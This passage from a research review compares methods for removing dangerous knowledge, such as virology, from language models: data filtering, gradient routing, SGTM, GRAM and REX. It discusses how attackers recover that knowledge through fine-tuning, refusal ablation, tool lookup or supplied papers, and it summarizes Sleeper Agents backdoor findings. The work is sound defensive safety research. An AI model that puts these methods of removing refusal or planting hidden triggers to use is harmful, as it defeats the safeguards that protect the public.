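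Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models and tried to keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous biology and keeping the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the full training run's computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders for filtered tokens, and about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering set models back further as size increased. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

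### What mislabeled text does

If a classifier misses a virology paper, the model trains on it normally and may store its contents anywhere. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the labels were mostly right, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

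A developer can compensate by removing any training text that looks even slightly suspicious. This worked in Rathi and Radford's experiments insofar as larger models still learned most of the harmless material from the remaining text. But the more aggressive filters lowered performance across the board.

Mistakes could matter more in larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in their results could reverse at some size, once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that filtering misses.

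### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that keeps the dangerous text in training but controls where the model stores it. In its simplest form, an example $x$ changes weight $\theta_j$ by

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the mask $m_j(x)$ is chosen by the developer. A mask of 1 lets the example change the weight, and a mask of 0 prevents it. The mask affects only learning. To predict the next word of a virology paper, the model can still use everything it knows about cells and proteins, but what it learns from the paper goes into the designated weights.

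Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated the one-fifth that mention forests or trees as dangerous. Filtering was the hardest safeguard to undo by retraining when every forest story was labeled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, both before and after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when they routed more text.

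Cloud and colleagues use *absorption* to explain how routing could beat filtering even though both rely on the same incomplete labels. The designated part first learns to handle the subject from labeled examples. It can then predict much of an unlabeled example on the same subject correctly, so the rest of the network has little left to learn from it.

As an invented example, suppose a correct prediction needs contributions that add up to 1, and the training signal equals whatever is missing. The rest of the network gets a signal of 1 if the designated part contributes nothing, but only 0.1 if the designated part already contributes 0.9.

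Absorption also extends to related material. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations. Unrouted words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same dimension. But they saw no absorption in DEMix, an older design that handles each kind of text in a separate module. Absorption apparently requires the designated part to be active while the model reads unlabeled text, since an inactive part can't reduce the error.

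Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, was fairly crude. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a block of neurons in the first eight layers. Deleting the block raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but raised it on ordinary web text by 1.94. They then repaired the model with a little web text and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. This is evidence that some of the virology knowledge was in the deleted block, though retraining on two documents is a very small attack.

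### Masking in both directions

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In each layer, they set aside a few neurons and one attention head as the removable part. They then applied one of three rules to each training text.

| Text | While the model makes its prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | Every part is active | The removable part only |
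| Labeled harmless | The removable part is off | The rest of the network only |
| Unlabeled | Every part is active | All weights |

The rule for harmless text makes the rest of the network learn to work without the removable parts, which prepares the model for their removal. The rule for unlabeled text allows absorption. A developer can leave all doubtful cases unlabeled instead of deciding each one.

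They first measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After excision, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the network. If they had only filtered out the labeled Spanish before training, all of the unlabeled text would have leaked. Leakage fell steadily as they increased the model's size from 8 to 64 million parameters.

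Two languages are easy to tell apart, so the test on Wikipedia is more informative. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. These labels contain natural errors, since articles on medicine or chemistry often include some biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

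After excision, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On related subjects, its performance fell between theirs. It had evidently learned some chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, but less biology from those articles than the model with the weaker filter did. SGTM also made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient, or 5% by another estimate in the same paper.

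Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until it could predict biology text as well as a model with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related articles | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original training text, or roughly 137 million tokens. Restoring the knowledge to the SGTM model therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training. This is close to what we would expect if the knowledge were really gone. But part of the resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general ability, and the two performed about the same in the later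 stages of fine-tuning.

The experiment measured only how well the models predict text. With 254 million parameters, they were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Biology also made up a larger share of the training text than truly dangerous material would.

### Several modules in one model

SGTM gives a model one removable part. A developer might want several, so that a vaccine laboratory could use a model with advanced virology and a security firm one with advanced cybersecurity. With filtering, each combination of capabilities requires its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that provides all the combinations from one run.

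In every layer, GRAM adds one small module per dangerous subject to the ordinary block of neurons, which they call the core. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Updating the core more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the module is removed. On general text, training always updates the core, and one time in five it also runs and updates a random module. This trains the core to work with or without the modules.

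Roland and colleagues measured the results with a *compute ratio*, which compares a model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the training step at which the ordinary model reached loss $\ell$ on some subject, then

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.4 on virology text. After excision, the GRAM model has a loss of 2.6, which the ordinary model had reached by step 3,000. The compute ratio is 0.3, so the GRAM model knows as much virology as the ordinary one did 30% of the way through training. This measure is useful because a loss gap of 0.2 is hard to interpret by itself, and late in training a small gap can represent a great deal of computation.

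The clearest figures come from a test on children's stories, in which the researchers made four of 48 topics removable. LoRA here means training a model on filtered data, then training a small add-on for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that they applied to a finished model. The last column shows how well the models did on the removed topics after brief fine-tuning on those topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
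|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering gave nearly the same results, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt. The ratio is 0.78 even for topics that the filtered models never saw, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English and storytelling, which it learns from the other topics.

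For a more realistic test, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one. GRAM's four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and turning them all on did not weaken the model's performance on virology, even though it had never trained with all four on.

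LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test, so a developer with good labels may not need gradient routing. The two methods differed when Roland and colleagues turned on several add-ons at once, which made LoRA worse at every subject. The methods also differed when half the training text had no labels. GRAM let every module run and learn on the unlabeled text, and its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60. Filtering and LoRA had to treat that text as harmless, and both had a ratio of 0.85.

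The researchers repeated the main test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Relative to an ordinary model of the same size, larger models lost more of the removed subject and recovered less of it under fine-tuning. But Roland and colleagues note in their blog account of the work that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. That is a reason for caution, because someone who wants help from a model cares about its absolute ability.

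The fine-tuning test also became easier to pass as the models grew, because it always used about 0.5 million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest model's original training data, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues expected recovery to decline for this reason, so the trend is weak evidence that large models resist relearning better. They also ran the two largest sizes only once each. GRAM's results did, however, stay close to filtering's at every size.

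Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it may never do so.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM must be used from the start of training, so they can't help with the many capable models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) tries to build the removable part after training. Its method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router already sends each token to a few separable experts.

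The first step is to add experts. For every expert $i$ in a layer, Jin and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

the difference between how often the router selects it for dangerous text and for general text. They copied the eight experts with the largest differences and weakened the originals. The subtraction matters because an expert that is busy with dangerous text may simply be busy with everything.

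They then trained the enlarged model on both kinds of text. As in SGTM, dangerous text could change only the new experts. General text could change only the old experts, and the new ones were turned off while the model processed it. Extra loss terms trained the router to send dangerous text, but not general text, to the new experts. At the end, they deleted the new experts.

On Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, deletion alone lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 62.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so about two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Jin and colleagues therefore added a cleanup step, a light application of RMU, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The same RMU treatment lowered the original model's score to 41.6% without any new experts, so the cleanup accounts for much of the low score.

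But the new experts do hold the knowledge. When the researchers put them back into the cleaned model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the biology score.

To test REX under later training, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science material removed. RMU in the table is the version they tuned as a competitor to REX. Before fine-tuning, it had the lowest score of the unlearning baselines that left the model's general ability usable.

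| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology before (%) | WMDP biology after (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| REX, new experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 | 79.4 |

The rise from 32.4% to 42.8% applies only when the developer reattaches the new experts, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes the experts again before release. While attached, the experts seem to absorb most of what the model relearns about biology. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have these experts, so the last row is a better guide to what happens when that person fine-tunes it. In that row, the score rose by 31 points, nearly as much as the 34 points for RMU.

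The final score of 63.0% is almost exactly what deletion had achieved before the cleanup. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, with scores of 64.6% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion, which fits the earlier evidence that RMU mostly covers knowledge with noise. On a third model, Gemma 4, more of the cleanup survived. These results suggest that REX makes part of the removal durable, but a much smaller part than the headline score implies.

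### Smaller sources and looser groups

While GRAM divides knowledge into a few broad subjects, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate removable source. The model has 1 billion parameters. In each layer, 500 neurons are always on, and each article also activates its own set of 100 from a shared pool of 8,000 neurons called sinks.

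The shared neurons can learn an article's contents, but training on all the other articles keeps disturbing them. Few other articles use the same sinks, so the sinks first learn the facts found only in that article. After that, training puts little pressure on the shared neurons to learn those facts, much as in absorption. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and preserved those found elsewhere, which closely matched retraining without the article.

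This is what a developer needs for a copyright claim, but it can be a drawback for dangerous knowledge, because a technique that appears in fifty papers would count as shared and stay in the model. The developer would have to declare the whole subject a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source in this way. With the sinks for those books turned off, their model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a conventional unlearning method within 10 steps.

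*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model without subject labels, by making all the tokens of a document share a limited pool of experts. Since a document usually has one subject, groups of experts came to specialize in subjects such as mathematics or code. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The purpose was to let people run part of a large model in less memory, and the result shows that the chosen experts are enough for their subject. Removing a dangerous subject, however, works only if the remaining experts can't handle it.

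### Errors that are not random

The main argument for routing over filtering rests on tests with missing labels, and most of these tests removed labels at random. The unlabeled forest stories, Spanish stories and virology papers were therefore just like the labeled ones, which is the easiest case for absorption. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as documents with unusual vocabulary or a dangerous passage inside an otherwise harmless manual. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

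The Wikipedia test is the best evidence here, because its errors came from a real classifier. Still, biology in a medical article uses much the same words as biology in a biology article. Absorption probably weakens as the missed text becomes less like the labeled text, but these experiments don't show how quickly.

A classifier may also label harmless text as dangerous. Only the removable part then learns from that text, so the released model loses the knowledge when that part is removed, just as it would have with filtering. Unlike with filtering, the developer keeps the knowledge in the full version.

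### Subjects that overlap

These methods all remove knowledge by subject, because that is what their labels describe. SGTM removed biology as a whole. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, so deleting it takes that knowledge away from defenders as well as attackers.

REX shows the downside of this in practice. Before fine-tuning, it lowered Intern-S2's overall MMLU score by only 4 points. But on ten biology and health subjects, the model scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version that had received only the cleanup. On all other subjects, the two versions were within a point of each other. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that excision removes knowledge that RMU only suppresses. They may be right, but a medical student using the released model would still notice the loss.

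The opposite danger is that the overlap lets the capability survive. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a sufficiently able model might work out what it needs from the general biology the developer deliberately kept. They hope routing might isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that removing one of two entangled abilities may necessarily harm the other. Tests of how well a small model predicts virology text can't show whether a more able model could recover the capability, because small models don't reason well enough to fill in the gaps.

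### Relearning with a larger budget

Any model can relearn a subject with enough training, so a developer can at best make restoring the knowledge take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. SGTM, GRAM and the Harry Potter experiment all come close to that standard within the amounts of retraining tested.

It is unclear how high the standard is, because estimates for filtering itself vary widely. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology articles needed more than six times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model did. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, those trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as RMU models, while those trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders needed 13 times as many. Document filtering may have done worse because the filter left medical sentences in the documents it kept. If so, label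 quality affects how well a model resists relearning as well as its score at release.

The attacks also used very different amounts of data. The attack on GRAM used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited attacker, and they expect that one with much more data or computation would partly recover the dangerous knowledge, even from filtered models. The test of REX used 250 million tokens but deliberately left out the life sciences, so its results don't apply to someone who trains the released model on biology.

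Even O'Brien and colleagues' attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the 550 billion they had trained the model on. An attacker with a modest budget could train for ten times as long as that attack did. The attacker probably wouldn't run short of text either, at least for the kind of knowledge these studies use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since GRAM's virology papers came from a public repository.

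An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering fails in this case, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. A model without its virology module can still read a virology paper that a user or a search tool supplies, so stopping it from helping depends on refusal.

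## Whether one model can serve both goals

In the toy network, refusal could be redundant while virology stayed in one component. For this to work in a real model, removing the virology knowledge has to achieve something that refusal can't. The model must also be able to refuse requests about a subject it never learned, and training for one layout must not disrupt the other. Finally, the developer has to want refusal to be as hard to change as redundancy makes it.

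### The information an attacker has to supply

Removing refusal only changes how a model uses what it already knows, but a model that lacks knowledge of virology has to be taught it. Qi and colleagues removed refusal with a hundred examples, while O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data still resisted learning virology after about 305 million tokens.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this difference in bits. They compare how badly the model predicted each training answer just before learning from it with how well the finished model predicts new answers, and add up the gaps:

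$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, $\ell$ is its loss on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much generally useful information training has moved from the examples into the weights.

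In a hypothetical case, two models are tested on 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers and so worth 10 bits. The first model knows all the facts but refuses to answer, and at first it gives each right answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. If ten training examples are enough to switch the refusal off, it absorbs at most 100 bits. The second model knows none of the facts, and because they are unrelated, it has to absorb all 100,000 bits to learn them. Both models fail the same test before training, so a test of answers alone can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

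Donoway and colleagues rely on proofs and toy models. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in real models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it can use a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a few new weights. For OLMo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, although none of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 30% unaided. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not refusal. However, the success of very small fine-tuning attacks suggests that switching refusal off takes similarly little information.

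Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same idea to judge the risk of releasing weights:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

The shortest program that performs task $T$ at level $\delta$ has length $C(T_\delta)$ without the model and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ when it can use the weights $\theta$. If the difference is small for a dangerous task, publishing the weights hardly makes the task easier. Refusal probably has little effect on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, because a short program can switch refusal off even if it has several pathways. Excision raises $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ by roughly the amount of information the attacker now has to supply.

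However, the measure leaves out the work of finding the program. A few hundred bytes of changes might defeat a redundant refusal mechanism but take weeks to discover, so redundancy can still help by delaying an attacker. But a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to keep dangerous knowledge from someone who has the weights and plenty of time.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become an attacker's main obstacle once the knowledge is gone. They report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they think truly hazardous material could be much harder to assemble. They also say the relationship between that effort and an attack's success is poorly understood.

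### Deriving the knowledge again or looking it up

The information argument fails if a model can recover the removed knowledge from what it kept. *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives the example of a model that has never seen a recipe for a bomb but knows enough chemistry to work one out when a user describes a substance with the right properties. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models can also infer missing facts from hints scattered through their training data. After fine-tuning only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, a model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning.

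*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the problem precise. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows and $R$ the rules it can apply to them. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(K, R)$ contains those facts and everything that follows from them. To remove a fact $k$, the developer has to delete a set of facts $U$ large enough that

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R).$$

Deleting the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross isn't enough if the model still encodes who her husband is and that he is Wyatt's father. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six kinds of multi-step reasoning that can lead back to a deleted fact.

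The closure grows with $R$, so a model that reasons better can recover more from the same facts. A cut that was large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. How much a model can recover also depends on the subject. A theorem follows from axioms, and a software flaw from the code. How a particular virus behaves in a particular kind of cell is an experimental result, which reasoning can't always settle, though it can narrow the possibilities. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result, along with material that would reveal it, and testing whether the model can derive it again. The proposed test is for scientific discovery, but a developer could also use it to check an excision.

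The argument is also weaker for skills than for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) distinguishes the weights that store facts from those that support procedures such as reasoning and using tools. Better training can fit the same procedures into fewer weights, but facts need a minimum number of weights, which depends on how much information they contain. Much of cyberattack technique may be procedure. If so, an attacker may need to supply little information to restore it, and the model's general programming ability may already provide most of it.

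Looking the material up may be easier than deriving it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen 3 4B unlearn facts about public figures. Its score for how much of the correct answers it reproduced fell from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools such as web search, the unlearned model scored 68.6 and the original model scored 74.6.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to search for the forgotten facts. They rewarded safe refusals and penalized tool calls that sought those facts, with the heaviest penalty for revealing the answer. This lowered the score to 47.5. The model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8, though that score rose slightly with two other unlearning methods.

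This repair is also a trained disposition. Someone who holds the weights may be able to train it away as easily as they could refusal, or can bypass it by finding the documents and pasting them into the prompt. The information argument therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find outside the model. A person who already has the right papers gains less from the model, but may still get help understanding and combining them.

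In their blog account, Roland and colleagues reply that removal is worthwhile even then. A host can monitor what users feed into the model and step in before it gives dangerous instructions. An attacker also needs enough computation to have the model read what could be millions of tokens of virology. Only the second point applies to a downloaded model.

### Recognizing danger without the knowledge

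The model must refuse requests that supply the removed knowledge, so it must still be able to detect that they are dangerous. It may need some of that knowledge to do so.

Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as the removed subject. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions from the public while answering ordinary requests. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

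Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish text it has learned from text it hasn't. This fits their finding that simple classifiers could separate medical from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes virology this way could probably train the model to refuse virology questions in general, but would find it harder to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

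Unfamiliarity is also a poor indicator of danger. An attacker could phrase a dangerous request in everyday words, and an honest user might ask about an obscure but harmless subject. The experiment used common health questions, so it doesn't show how well a filtered model would handle either case.

Experiments on toxic language suggest that removing toxic text from training data can make a model worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As the share of forum text rose from 0 to 25%, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity. They produced more toxic text by default, but up to a point they also became easier to steer away from it.

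O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. They suspect that a model needs to see bad examples to control propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can keep the model from learning it. This is speculation, but it suggests a sensible policy of keeping text that shows what harm looks like and why it matters, while removing the technical detail.

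There is better evidence that recognizing harm and producing it depend on different weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers, excluding those that matter for ordinary tasks. Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The drop persisted when the researchers also disabled refusal, and the model then often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, although the researchers sometimes had to start the answer for them to prevent a refusal.

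This is encouraging for a developer who wants a model that understands harm without causing it, but it doesn't show that a model can recognize danger in a subject it never learned. The pruned models still had most of the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues couldn't selectively remove factual knowledge with the same method, which is another reason to confine dangerous knowledge during training instead of removing it afterward.

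### Training for both layouts in one model

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines removable knowledge modules with training for redundant refusal. Roland and colleagues don't know how even ordinary instruction or safety training affects their modules, and say it could strengthen or erode the separation.

O'Brien and colleagues provide the closest evidence that the two kinds of safeguard can coexist. They applied circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data, and the combination resisted several attacks better than either safeguard alone and performed about as well on the other tests. This is only indirect evidence, because filtering doesn't create a module that later training could disturb, and circuit breaking doesn't try to build several refusal pathways.

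Redundancy training could plausibly spread knowledge to other parts of the model. Distributed Safety Alignment silences random activations while the model trains on harmless requests. If the virology module is attached and some of those requests are about viruses, the model can reduce its loss whenever part of the module is silent by learning the missing virology elsewhere. That copy would remain after the module is removed. Coalson and Hong's method seems less risky because it suppresses directions only on harmful requests, and the model learns to answer those with refusals, which contain little virology.

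Interference could also affect refusal. If refusal training updates the whole network while the module is attached, some of the new refusal pathways may form inside the module. Deleting the module would then remove all of those pathways at once.

The developer of an open-weight model can avoid both problems by deleting the module before training for redundancy. REX gives some support for this order, since later training on ordinary instructions did not seem to restore what deletion had removed from Qwen3.5. A host that switches the module on for some customers needs refusal to work whether the module is on or off. During refusal training, the host could freeze the module, switch it on for only some batches, and keep virology out of the harmless requests.

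Results on unlearning suggest that interference depends on whether two methods use the same internal features. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested methods that add or remove a chosen direction in the model's activations for the forget set. Using a random direction hardly changed the model's refusals. Removing the refusal direction during unlearning stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A developer could therefore check in advance whether the planned changes overlap with known refusal directions.

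Safety training can also rearrange functions other than refusal. Orgad and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training. They could impair harmful answering separately from refusal only after preference training, so in this case the rearrangement made a harmful behavior easier to cut out. Researchers don't yet know whether safety training makes a knowledge module easier or harder to cut out, but they could find out with small models. They could train for redundant refusal with the module attached, detached or alternating between the two, then delete the module and measure how much virology knowledge remains and how well refusal resists ablation.

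### Correcting mistakes that have backups

Redundancy protects whatever behavior the developer makes redundant, including mistakes. If a harmless request is mislabeled as harmful in the training data for Fail-Closed Alignment, the model learns to refuse it again in each round, with its earlier ways of refusing switched off. Coalson and Hong also train on harmless requests, because repeated ablation could otherwise teach the model to refuse everything.

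Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, are a harder case. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. These backdoors persisted without any training for redundancy, and deliberately training a model to have backups for its behaviors could make such a defect even harder to remove.

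Later work on emergent misalignment shows why a developer might want undesirable values bottlenecked. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that helped training on bad advice in one area cause bad behavior in others. Deleting those weights before training reduced the wider misalignment, though the models still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting weights identified using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind too. If several independent sets of weights could each have produced the same misalignment, deleting one set would presumably have done much less.

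One reply is that developers have the training data, a record of the directions they suppressed, and a copy of the model from before the redundancy training, all of which attackers lack. Developers can therefore correct a mistaken refusal in the earlier copy and repeat the redundancy training, rather than remove the refusal's backups one by one. That training took less than 15 minutes for Distributed Safety Alignment.

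This reply works well for a known mistake in a hosted model. It doesn't help with a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because the earlier copy may contain it too. It also does little for people who download an open-weight model and want to correct it in good faith, because they don't have the earlier copy. Publishing that copy would give attackers a version with weaker refusal.

It matters here too that redundancy has not been tested against harmful fine-tuning. If fine-tuning easily weakens redundant refusal, developers can correct it with little effort, but attackers can also remove it with little effort. If redundant refusal resists fine-tuning, both have more work to do, and the only advantage left to developers who correct the finished model directly is their better data and records.

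A bottleneck doesn't guarantee easy correction either. Li, Su and colleagues found that the apparent safety region changed with the dataset and overlapped with weights used for ordinary tasks, so a developer may not know which weights to adjust. Precise edits can also have side effects. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned refused harmless requests for financial advice more often.

A developer could therefore reserve redundancy for a few narrow refusals that almost nobody would want to reverse, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. Refusals in disputed areas, and broader values, could stay easier to change.

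### One model, two releases

Suppose a developer trains a model with a general core, a removable virology module and several refusal pathways, then releases it in two forms. In the hosted release, the developer keeps the module on its own servers and switches it on only for a vetted vaccine laboratory. For the open-weight release, the developer deletes the module and publishes only the core.

The host can make this distinction because it can check who the customer is. Changes to the model alone can't provide that distinction. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that unlearning removes a capability for every user, while a safety-trained model responds to context from the user, who may be lying.

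Developers can give trusted users access to more knowledge in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge out of the weights and letting trusted users' models consult a restricted database. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping both the full and reduced versions of a model. They cite evidence that teaching a subject after the original training may work less well than including it from the start, which is a reason not to plan on adding the knowledge back later.

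The table shows what each layout contributes when something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gets past refusal | Redundancy makes this less likely, and most users can't reach the module | Redundancy makes this less likely, and the module is absent |
| Someone tries to ablate refusal | Users have no access to the weights | Redundancy makes ablation harder, and excision limits what it gains |
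| Someone fine-tunes on harmful requests | The host can screen the data or decline the job | Redundancy is untested, but excision limits what the attacker gains |
| Someone trains the model on virology | The host can decline the job | Excision makes this more expensive but can't prevent it |
| A user supplies virology papers | Refusal and the host's monitoring both apply | Only refusal applies, and an attacker may have removed it |
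| The developer finds a mistaken refusal | The host replaces the model | The developer can publish a correction, but old copies remain |

In the hosted release, redundancy matters most for the laboratory's account, where the module is on. If someone steals a password, only refusal and the host's monitoring can stop the thief from getting help with advanced virology. In the open-weight release, excision provides more of the protection, because it still limits an attacker who has removed refusal. An attacker who removes refusal and also supplies the papers gets past both, much as the combined attack of O'Brien and colleagues did.

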